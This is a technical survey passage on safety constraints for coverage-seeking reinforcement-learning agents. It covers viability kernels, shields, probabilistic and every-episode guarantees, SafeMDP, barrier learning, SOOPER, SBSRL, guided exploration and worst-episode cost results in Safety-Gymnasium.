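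The guarantee holds only if the episode begins inside the kernel. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safe behaviour from other states. In the running example, the agent chooses its starting state. If the environment instead placed it in one of the 100 states at random, a tenth of episodes would begin in a hazard, so no policy could meet the constraint.

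The kernel may also contain states that the agent cannot reach. In the building with a hazardous doorway, all 99 safe states are viable, but the agent can reach only the 50 on its side of the doorway, so the constraint lowers the maximum entropy by 0.693 nats rather than 0.105. If crossing does little harm, an almost-sure budget of 1 would be a better choice.

### A grid beside a cliff

Random movement can make a hard constraint much more restrictive. Consider a hypothetical 10 by 10 grid of safe cells, with a cliff along the southern side and walls along the other three. The agent can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stand still. If its movements are reliable, all 100 cells are viable, and the only forbidden action is stepping south from the row beside the cliff. The agent can walk a circuit through every cell and reach an entropy of 4.605 nats.

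Now suppose every action, including standing still, has a 0.001 probability of slipping, which moves the agent one cell in any of the four directions with equal probability. Every action in the row beside the cliff can now end in a fall, so the first round deletes that row. The agent can slip from the next row into the deleted one, so the second round deletes that row too. After ten rounds the kernel is empty.

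The result is the same if the slip probability is one in a billion. This result is formally correct, because every policy falls with probability one over an endless run. But with a slip probability of 0.001, an agent that always heads north from the top row would survive for about 10³⁶ steps on average. The deletion procedure treats this agent the same as one that walks along the edge.

An agent that starts in the top row is certain to survive nine steps, because it takes ten southward slips in a row to reach the cliff. In episodes of ten steps or more, survival isn't certain from any starting cell.

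If standing still is free of slips, the kernel changes to include all 100 cells, because the deletion procedure removes every movement in the row beside the cliff but keeps standing still. Avoiding hazards can still leave the agent unable to move. If it slips into this row, it must stand still for ever, because any attempt to leave could end in a fall.

A coverage-seeking agent would enter this row on purpose. Suppose it can choose its starting cell and slips are rare enough to ignore. Like the trap policy, it can visit the 90 cells in the other rows once each, then step into a random cell beside the cliff at step 91 and stay there until step 100. This gives uniform occupancy and an entropy of 4.605 nats. The agent could also follow the early-entry policy's pattern and spend a tenth of its episodes standing beside the cliff from the first step. The constraint permits both policies, although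 the agent loses its ability to move in every episode under the first and in a tenth of episodes under the second.

Adding the row beside the cliff to the hazard set does not solve this, because the agent can then only stand still in the next row. Repeating the correction eventually leaves no cells where the agent can move freely. Moldovan and Abbeel require a minimum probability of return, which directly addresses the agent's ability to leave but accepts some risk.

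### When no action is certain to be safe

Critics of hard constraints can argue that certainty is the wrong standard for real machines because it can leave the kernel empty. Motor and sensor noise often has no strict upper limit, so any action might lead anywhere with some tiny probability. No policy can then meet the constraint, so it doesn't help a designer choose between policies.

When no action meets the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's preemptive shield allows the actions with the lowest risk. If slips are possible everywhere and the shield calculates risk over an unlimited future, every action in the grid has a risk of 1, including stepping off the cliff, so the shield would allow all of them and give no protection. If it calculates risk over only the next 100 steps, it sends the agent to the top row and keeps it there, and coverage falls to little more than ten cells.

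One response is to assume bounded noise. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, describe established control methods that guarantee safety in the worst case, mainly by tightening the constraints so that the system keeps some distance from the hazard. In the grid, a designer might assume that the agent never slips twice in a row. The agent can then slip from the second row towards the cliff and be certain of stepping back. It can move freely in 90 cells and enters the row beside the cliff only by accident, so its highest entropy is about 4.50 nats. It has to remember whether its last step was a slip.

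Safety is then certain only if the assumption holds. If slips are independent with a probability of 0.001, two in a row occur in about one 100-step episode in 10,000. Most of these double slips are harmless because they happen far from the edge or in other directions. An agent that covers the 90 cells evenly would fall in fewer than one episode in a million. A hard constraint seems reasonable here, provided that the designer also estimates how often the assumption fails.

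Another option is to permit a small probability of failure, as chance constraints and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) do. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines this with a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible. It divides the total permitted probability ε between the steps, for example by allowing ε/T at each of T steps. The agent may take an action if the probability of a later violation, assuming the backup policy takes over after that action, is below that step's allowance. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

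In the grid with slips everywhere, ε = 0.1 and 100 steps allow a risk of 0.001 per step. Moving sideways beside the cliff has a risk of about 0.0005, including the step needed to leave, so the agent can cover all 100 cells. If it spends ten steps per episode in that row, it falls in about 0.25% of episodes. With ε = 0.01, the allowance falls to 0.0001 per step and the agent may no longer enter the row deliberately, even though a total risk of 0.25% would be within the 1% limit. Dividing the limit equally between steps can therefore be stricter than the overall limit requires.

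A designer can also provide a reliable recovery action. If the agent in the grid had a tether that always pulled it one row north without slipping, every cell would be viable and the agent could leave the row beside the cliff. It still could not walk along the edge, but it could step into each cell from above and return. If the recovery policy is learned, someone has to check that it works. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) warns that a neural network can classify an unsafe state as safe because it resembles a safe one.

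### Action entropy and the distance from hazards

A reward for random actions can make an agent keep its distance from the boundary of the permitted set. Massiani and colleagues examine this effect using action entropy, which measures how evenly a policy chooses among the actions in the current state. Action entropy differs from state entropy, since a deterministic circuit through all the safe states has the highest possible state entropy but zero action entropy.

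Their agent maximises its expected task reward plus α times the discounted sum of action entropies,

Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)),

where α is called the temperature. In a state with n safe actions, a safe policy can have an action entropy of at most ln n. The agent therefore tends to avoid states with few safe actions, and also states that lead to them.

In the grid where every action except standing still can slip, maximising action entropy discourages the agent from entering the row beside the cliff, while maximising state entropy encourages it. Only one action is permitted in that row, so its action entropy is zero, but its ten cells count as much as any others towards state entropy. A bonus for action entropy could therefore offset some of the incentive to go there, but it would make coverage less even.

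Massiani and colleagues first tested the effect in a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. Each step outside the target cost 1. When the cliff was fenced off, cells next to it had three actions instead of four. As the temperature rose, the agent's most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target.

They then remove the fence and penalise falls instead. At any positive temperature, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, so, as with state entropy, no finite penalty makes it completely safe. They therefore relax the definition of safety, calling a policy δ-safe if, in every viable state, each action that leads out of the kernel has probability at most δ. They prove that for any positive δ, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe and brings it as close as desired to the optimal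 policy with a fence.

The limit δ applies to each action at each step, not to a whole episode. If an agent spends 100 steps in cells with one fatal action each and takes that action with probability 0.01, it survives only about 37% of episodes. The penalty must also grow with the temperature, since a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty. If the penalty comes only at the moment of failure, the required penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps between leaving the kernel and failing. With the discount factor used, 0.95, a penalty 50 steps away has only about 8% of its original weight.

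To remove the remaining risk, they use the policy's mode, which takes only the most likely action in each state. The mode is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. This works well for an agent with a task, but it is less suitable for one that covers states through random choices, because the mode discards that randomness unless several actions are exactly tied.

They also trained agents to balance a pendulum without letting it tilt to 90 degrees, with a reward that encouraged a lean of 40 degrees. The motor, with a maximum torque of 2, was too weak to hold the pendulum at that angle, so the target lay outside the kernel. They added no noise during training, but in tests they added random disturbances to the mode's actions. They tested 25 trained policies per temperature, for 100 episodes each.

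| Temperature | Episodes without failure, disturbances up to 1 | Episodes without failure, disturbances up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% |

The policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and earned less reward. Results for a simulated hopping robot followed the same trend but varied widely between training runs, and at high temperatures some agents learned to stand still. The evidence that action entropy makes the mode robust is experimental, and Massiani and colleagues leave a precise theory to future work.

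Aydeniz and colleagues found that rewarding random actions worked badly under a tight safety limit, which may seem to conflict with these results. Their method probably did badly because the agents learned under a limit on expected cost, and random actions caused collisions that used up the budget. In the tests by Massiani and colleagues, the agents no longer chose actions at random.

### Guardian

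A designer can also let the learning algorithm propose any action and enforce safety with a separate filter. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that learns from both recorded data and new experience. A fixed rule g(s, a) equals 1 if action a is permitted in state s and 0 otherwise. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter executes the closest permitted one.

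The filter also changes how the agent learns. Ordinary value estimates include every action the policy might take next, even those the filter would block. Cai and colleagues include only permitted actions, a method they call a guarded backup. When they kept the filter but removed the guarded backup, performance collapsed partway through training, although the agent remained about as safe.

In 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience each, the method had a mean score of 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best other method, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human scores 1. The medians were much closer, at 1.25 and 1.23. The agent also covered more states, and visited them more evenly, than agents with three other safety methods, and it nearly matched an agent without a filter. This suggests that a hard filter need not reduce exploration much. However, the training objective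 rewards action entropy, so the experiments do not show how an agent that maximises state entropy would behave.

Violations still occurred in tests on the game Seaquest, so the safety results fall short of a hard constraint. The median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the next best method. The preprint also appears unfinished, since two figures have placeholder captions and the method's Seaquest score is 7,245 in one comparison and 3,062 in another.

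Cai and colleagues prove that their value estimates converge, assuming that the sets of states and actions are finite and that every state has at least one permitted action. They take the rule g as given, so the proof does not show that the rule keeps the agent out of hazards. For example, a rule that forbids only moves straight over the cliff would let the car at speed 3 brake to speed 2 and end up one cell from the edge, with every action forbidden. If the designer derives the rule from the viability kernel, every state in the kernel has a permitted action, and an agent that starts in the kernel never reaches a state without one.

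## Which guarantees hold while the agent is still learning

A planner can compute the viability kernel only if it knows which transitions are possible. An agent that has to find this out by acting may enter hazards before it learns where they are. A safety guarantee for such an agent therefore has to specify which part of training it covers.

### Final policy, average and every episode

Papers often state three different claims in similar words:

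- Final-policy guarantee: the policy that training produces meets the limit.
- Average guarantee: the cost averaged over all of training meets the limit.
- Every-episode guarantee: each policy the agent uses during training meets the limit.

Suppose a coverage-seeking agent trains for 1,000 episodes in the environment with 100 states, with an expected-cost budget of 1. For the first 100 episodes its safety weight is zero, so it covers all the states evenly at an average cost of 10. The weight then rises enough that the agent avoids the hazards almost completely in the other 900 episodes. The average cost over training is 0.1 · 10 = 1, which equals the budget, and the final policy also meets it. Yet each of the first 100 policies has an expected cost ten times the budget. If the hazards were traps, the agent could have ended every one of those 100 episodes in a trap.

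A stricter average counts only the excess over the budget, so episodes below the budget cannot offset those above it. In this example, it is 0.1 · 9 = 0.9 per episode instead of zero.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that many algorithms for constrained decision processes ensure safety only at convergence. CEM's epoch-by-epoch cost curves also show the difference between safety during learning and safety at convergence.

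Even a guarantee that holds in every training episode limits only what the chosen constraint measures. For example, an expected-cost budget of 10 would still allow the concentrated policy throughout training.

### Why safety from the first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One is catastrophic and the other is harmless, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which. If it takes the first action with probability p, its probability of catastrophe is p if the first action is the catastrophic one and 1 − p if the second is. One of these is at least one half. With n untried actions of which only one is harmless, the worst-case probability of catastrophe is at least 1 − 1/n. No learning algorithm can improve on these bounds, because the agent has to choose before it has any data on the actions.

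An agent with an ordinary reward can sometimes stay safe while learning by repeating what has worked before, but a coverage-seeking agent cannot do this without giving up its objective. Its entropy bonus is highest for states it has never visited, and exploration methods that reward uncertainty steer it towards the actions it knows least about. If it eventually tries every action, it will also try any that are catastrophic.

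Several papers acknowledge this limit. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call it impossible to keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge about safety. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as generally ill-posed without assumptions about the dynamics. Methods that promise safety during training therefore assume one or more of the following:

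- a set of starting states that are known to be safe
- smooth costs, so that similar states are similarly dangerous
- a backup policy that already meets the limit
- an emergency stop that works in every state
- a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable
- a known model, from which a planner can compute a shield

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) presents MASE, a method that limits the cost of each step and relies on an emergency stop. MASE estimates the cost of every action along with a margin of error, and permits an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. Under a limit of 0.3, it therefore rules out an action with an estimated cost of 0.2 and a margin of 0.15, although that action may well be safe. If the agent reaches a state where no action is permitted, it makes an emergency stop and returns to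 the start.

The agent also receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop. The penalty is inversely proportional to the smallest margin of error among the actions in that state, so it is small early in training, when the stop may have been unnecessary, and large once the estimates are precise. If the margins are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability no step during training breaks the limit.

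The assumption that the stop can bring the agent back from any state excludes traps. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this assumption restrictive in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, because the stop can in effect stop time wherever the agent is. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural for safety-critical uses with human supervision, but concede that intervention may be too expensive in hazardous places.

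### Growing a certified safe set

Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states known to be safe and extends it by measurement. It assumes that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the agent knows which one. The agent does not know the safety value r(s) of each state, which must be at least a threshold h, but it can take noisy measurements of r(s) in the states it visits.

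SafeMDP models r with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every state, including unvisited ones. It also uses a known limit L on how much r can change per unit of distance. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on r(s) for every state.
2. It classifies a state as safe if a state in the current set has a lower bound that stays at or above h after subtracting L times the distance between them. With h = 0, L = 0.1 per metre and a lower bound of 0.35, this certifies everything within 3.5 metres.
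3. It adds a certified state to the set only if the agent can reach it from the set in one step and can return through certified states.
4. It looks for states in the set where a favourable measurement would certify at least one new state. The agent takes a safe path to the most uncertain of these and measures there.

The rounds end when no such state remains or when the uncertainty is below a chosen accuracy ε.

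The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits has a safety value of at least h. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements, the set of states certified as safe includes every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start with accuracy ε. The safety guarantee applies to each state in every episode, and δ bounds the probability of a violation over all of exploration, so the risk does not build up across episodes as it does with a separate chance constraint on each one.

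The return requirement makes SafeMDP stricter than the viability kernel. In the slippery grid where only standing still was reliable, it would exclude the row beside the cliff because the agent can never safely leave that row. The kernel includes the row because the agent can stay safe there by standing still.

The method requires smoothness. In the 100-state environment, every state is one step from every other, so suppose all the distances are equal. If a single state is hazardous, smoothness implies that no state's safety value is high enough to certify another at that distance. An agent that starts with 20 known safe states would never add another, and its entropy could not exceed ln 20 = 2.996 nats, compared with 4.500 nats if it could cover all 90 safe states.

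Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated Mars rover in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. They compared it with four other ways of exploring, for up to 525 measurements each:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| Safe, but without targeting states that could extend the set | Safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
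| Safe, but without the return requirement | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Most uncertain transition anywhere | Crossed into the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover that always sought the most uncertain transition is the closest of these to an unconstrained coverage-seeking agent, although it sought information rather than even coverage.

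The experiment used narrower confidence bounds than the theorem requires. Their width depends on a factor β, which the theorem sets at 300 · ln³(t/δ) times a measure of how much t measurements can reveal, plus a constant. For the first measurement and δ = 0.05, the multiplier 300 · ln³(t/δ) alone is about 8,000. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2 throughout, which puts the lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. A Gaussian variable falls below such a bound about 8% of the time. They say this choice aims for safety in each round, not jointly over all rounds, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the successful run.

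### Learning from observed failures

The barrier learner that Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, propose needs neither smoothness nor a safe starting set, but it allows the agent to fail. It assumes a finite environment and a damage signal d, which is 1 if a transition caused damage and 0 otherwise. It keeps a table B(s, a), initially zero everywhere, and updates it after each transition from s to s′:

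B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + ln(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

If an action causes damage, ln(1 − d) is minus infinity, and the action's entry stays there permanently. The same happens if the action leads to a state where every action's entry is already minus infinity. The agent chooses only among actions whose entry is still zero, and an ordinary learning algorithm can optimise the reward among them.

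Suppose an agent on a ledge has three possible actions, all of which cause a fall. It must fall three times, once with each action, before the table marks the ledge as a dead end. The next time the agent steps onto the ledge, the table also rules out that step, and the training episode can stop there, before a fourth fall. The table thus rules out dangerous actions one step further back at a time, much as the deletion procedure for the viability kernel does, and a completed table permits the same actions.

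Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, prove how long this takes if the learner can sample any state-action pair directly. When it draws uniformly from the pairs it has not ruled out, the expected number of samples until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · ln(|S||A| + 1).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, and L is the lag, the longest the learner may have to wait to observe damage after an unsafe action. With eight state-action pairs, a lag of 2 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 5,300 samples. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose.

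This guarantee differs from all three in the list above. The learner becomes safe with probability one after a random time that is finite on average, and until then it may fail. An observer cannot be certain that this time has passed, because a long run without damage could also occur if the hazard were very rare.

The number of failures can be much smaller than the number of risky attempts. Castellano and colleagues show this in a simpler problem with no states, only a choice among actions. They define the agent's exposure as the number of times it takes an unsafe action. An action that causes damage with probability 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the exposure on average but causes damage only once, because the agent then discards it. The agent never discards an action that cannot cause damage.

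A second version of the algorithm tolerates actions whose damage probability is at most μ. One accident doesn't prove that an action is unacceptable, so after each attempt the algorithm runs a statistical test that compares μ and μ − ε as values for the action's damage probability. The test needs at most about 146 attempts on average to detect an unacceptable action when μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and the chance of rejecting an action whose damage probability is 0.05 or lower is at most 5%. The test may also reject some actions whose damage probability is between μ − ε and μ.

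A tabular agent also learns nothing about one action from trying another. In the environment with 100 states, each of the 90 safe states has ten moves into a hazard, so the table has 900 separate entries for hazardous moves. A coverage-seeking agent that tries everything suffers damage once for each entry, and if the hazards are traps, it loses a robot each time. If it knew in advance where every move led and only had to discover which states were hazardous, ten failures would be enough.

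Castellano and colleagues tested the original method in a small maze where hitting a wall counted as damage, with 1,000 agents for each algorithm. Agents with the barrier table learned the route to the goal about as fast as standard Q-learning agents. Their collisions levelled off, but the standard agents kept hitting walls despite a reward of minus infinity for each collision. One action in ten was random, and Castellano and colleagues point out that random exploration can pick an action however low its learned value.

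### Two guarantees for every training episode

Two papers from 2026 enforce an expected-cost budget throughout training, including the early stages. Neither limits the probability of a bad episode, the CVaR, the cost of each episode or the states the agent may enter.

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, requires a backup policy that meets the budget under every model the agent initially considers possible. Such a policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

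cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where past costs are discounted too. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost if the agent takes action a and the backup policy acts from then on. It includes a surcharge wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget d, the backup policy takes over.

The agent plans in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the backup policy would take over. Its final reward is then a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would still collect, so the agent learns to avoid the backup when it can safely do better. The agent also gets a bonus for model uncertainty, which leads it to collect data that will make the estimates less pessimistic.

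Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every training episode meets the discounted expected-cost budget. They also prove that the average reward the agent gives up per training episode shrinks to zero. The proofs assume Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics, rewards and costs with known constants, a model whose confidence bounds contain the true dynamics, and access to a safe backup policy.

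The check can limit cost in single episodes more tightly than the theorem guarantees. In the environment with 100 states, a budget of 10, no discounting and an exact model, a backup policy that stays among the safe states has no further cost, so the agent can take at most nine hazardous steps in any episode before the backup takes over. This rules out the concentrated policy. The protection is weaker when the backup's own cost is random. With traps, for example, the check allows the agent to enter one from step 92 onwards in every training episode, including the first.

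Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies for five simulated tasks under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. It also drove a remote-controlled race car around tyres, meeting the constraint and ending with about twice the backup policy's reward. The simulated costs were generally averages over 128 runs, so the simulations test the expected-cost guarantee and not the worst episodes.

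*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents SBSRL, an algorithm that checks a policy before the episode starts instead of intervening during it. SBSRL samples many possible models of the dynamics and updates them as data come in. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its best estimate of the dynamics, subject to two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be below the budget by a safety margin in every sampled model, and there must be enough uncertainty along its trajectory for the data to be informative. Exploration ends when no safe policy is informative enough.

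With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy SBSRL uses meets the undiscounted expected-cost budget. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, true dynamics within a known distance of a prior model, and at least one policy that meets the budget with room to spare under every admissible model. It also needs enough samples for one of them to be close to the truth:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−dₓ(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

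Here dₓ is the number of state dimensions, B bounds the error of the prior model, and φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ becomes stricter. For δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ(ζ) = 1, the bound requires about 1,200 models for two state dimensions and about 10⁵⁹ for 45, the size of the race car's observation in the SBSRL experiments. The car experiments used a set of neural networks instead, and the paper reports that far fewer samples than the bound requires are enough in practice.

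SBSRL stayed within the limit at every iteration in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs per task. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. On the race car, where cost measured the energy lost in collisions, SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in three runs, while the average-model version had higher costs.

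SBSRL's optimality guarantee is relative only to policies that the agent can reach from its initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe changes. This matters for coverage because the agent may never discover a safe route if every gradual change from its current route to that one passes through unsafe routes. Both works leave limits on individual states to future research.

### A guide trained in a controlled setting

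One practical way to obtain the required prior knowledge is to train the safe policy somewhere else. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) first trains a guide in a laboratory or simulator, where it receives safety costs but no task reward and is allowed to cause accidents. The guide's only goal is to explore within an expected-cost budget. Once the real task is known, a new policy, the student, learns it under the guide's protection.

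The guide helps the student in two ways. First, the student receives an extra reward for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The weight of this reward is the student's own safety multiplier, so its influence fades as the student becomes safe. Second, the guide can take control. In the more successful version, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first step with a positive cost and acts until the episode ends.

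Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets its budget in the controlled setting also meets the budget in the real setting, provided that expected costs carry over between the settings and the real budget is at least as large. The proof covers only the guide, and the evidence for the mixture of guide and student is experimental.

The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. The only methods that stayed safe throughout training were the version that switches between the student and the guide, and a competitor that had access to an expert already trained on the real task. Starting from a pretrained policy without a guide did not keep later learning safe. The student broke the safety limit early in training when it collected all the data itself. Having the guide collect all the data kept training safe, but the student did not learn a safe optimal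 policy.

The guide was rewarded for the distance it moved at each step and for varying its actions. A robot driving quickly in circles could also earn this reward, so the guide was not a full coverage-seeking agent. It still explored a larger area than a guide rewarded only for varied actions, and its students needed fewer interactions to learn good policies. Yang and colleagues left state entropy, the objective CEM's guide uses, for future work.

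Yang and colleagues exclude the guide's own training, including its accidents, from these results because it takes place in the controlled setting. They also argue that one guide can serve many later tasks.

Switching to the guide after the first cost works for hazards the agent can leave. A student that would have spent 100 steps among the hazards incurs a cost of 1 before the guide leads it away. In a trap, the switch comes too late because the robot can no longer get out. SOOPER's rule switches before the costly action, which prevents the fall if the model predicts it and the predicted cost would reach the budget.

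## What experiments show about cost in the worst episodes

An agent can meet its cost budget throughout training and still have a few very costly episodes. Most experiments report only average cost, so they cannot show how often this happens. Tetteh and Fleming measured the costliest episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and the cost budget was 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten costliest, which estimates CVaR at α = 0.1. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25.

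### Five standard algorithms

They first tested five algorithms that limit expected cost. Three of them add a multiplier to a general-purpose method: soft actor-critic (SAC), TRPO or PPO. The other two, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and First-Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), build the limit into each policy update. All five ran on PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, with three or four training runs each:

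| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Share of all cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO with multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO with multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. It would be 10% for the spread policy, about 15.5% for an agent that draws its next state at random, and 100% for the concentrated policy. The robots that did well at the task had fairly even costs across episodes, whereas the robots trained with CPO achieved little and incurred most of their cost in a few episodes.

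On two harder tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 246 to 455. Across all three tasks, this average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, so no policy was tail-safe.

Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average, so we cannot use their tails to judge how an agent behaves when it meets an expected-cost limit. In this comparison, only CPO on PointGoal1 had an average within the budget, but later tests on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, add two more cases. SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 8 and a tail of 76. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had an average of 20 and a tail of 204, which they report as 10.2 times the average. The ratio cannot exceed 10, so the average must have been at least 20.4 before rounding. In both cases, nearly all the cost fell in a tenth of the episodes, as under the concentrated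 policy.

The pattern depends on how the designer defines cost. *BCPPO* replaced the built-in hazard costs with a small cost for the size of each action and a large one when the robot's observations became unusually large, so every episode had some cost. With CPO on the navigation task Goal1, the worst of 20 test episodes had only about 1.5 times the average cost.

### Stricter constraints on crowded courses

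Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs): a critic predicts whether an action will lead to a violation later. In the basic version, the agent pursues reward where the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and minimises predicted violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state (4 runs): the agent observes its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
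- Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs): the critic still predicts average cost, but the multiplier responds to the costliest of the last ten training episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- Quantile critic (9 runs): the critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the agent pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

None of the penalty settings produced a policy that was safe in its worst episodes. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the return towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and was often higher than with weaker penalties. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting, and the average cost of the worst tenth stayed between 200 and 420.

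An agent can thus fail at its task and still be dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go for its task, which would make it hard to penalise dangerous behaviour without also discouraging the task. This does not fully explain why cost in the worst episodes remained so high after the return had collapsed. In separate tests of their own algorithm, the costliest navigation episodes accumulated cost over long stretches, so the robot may have spent much of those episodes inside hazards. The failure is consistent across methods, but each of the 38 runs used a different configuration with a single random seed, so the evidence for any one setting is weak.

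### Running robots with a speed limit

The same tail measure gave much better results for simulated running robots, whose only cost was 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared several algorithms with their own, OQ-SAC, an adaptation of ORAC that uses a fixed multiplier for each task. The table gives return first and then the average cost of the worst tenth:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC with multiplier | PPO with multiplier | WCSAC |
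|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

These figures are averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, so an average can be within the budget even when a run exceeded it. In every task, at least one PPO run exceeded the budget. One OQ-SAC run on Walker2d also did, with a tail cost of 28.3.

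Some agents were also tail-safe without a CVaR penalty. When Tetteh and Fleming made OQ-SAC penalise average cost instead, every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper was still tail-safe. Ordinary multiplier methods also produced some tail-safe policies when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although each result comes from a single training run. Keeping average cost within a budget of 5 guarantees only that the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 50 on average, so these agents did better than the constraint required.

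How each task defines cost may explain much of the difference. A running robot can avoid all cost by staying just below the speed limit, and on HalfCheetah this still earned a return near 2,900. A robot on a crowded course has to find a new safe route in every layout.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can limit cost in its worst episodes without losing return only if it often has episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the total.

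Part of this interpretation follows from the definition of the tail. If the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of at most 25, fewer than a tenth of all episodes can have a cost above 25. More than 90% of a tail-safe policy's episodes are therefore safe, and if its overall return is high, many of those must also be successful. The observation helps distinguish agents that cannot find safe, successful behaviour from agents that find it only occasionally, but it does not explain why only some tasks allow such behaviour.

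To examine this, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost grew with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards. In that run, six of the 100 episodes exceeded the budget, and their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116.2. An agent can therefore stay within budget in 94% of episodes and still have a severe tail cost.

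A single run per setting cannot separate the effect of the hazards from luck in training. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge a similar weakness in the broader comparison. The tail was controlled in every running task and no navigation task, so the type of robot, the task and the cost structure changed together.

### The missing test for coverage-seeking agents

All these agents maximise a task reward, so hazards are mostly obstacles to them, whereas a coverage-seeking agent gains entropy from visiting hazards. The navigation agents' failures show that an agent with a moderate average cost can still have episodes with very high cost, but not how large the tail would be for an entropy maximiser. Such an agent is less likely to respond to a strict limit by standing still, because that would give it almost no entropy.

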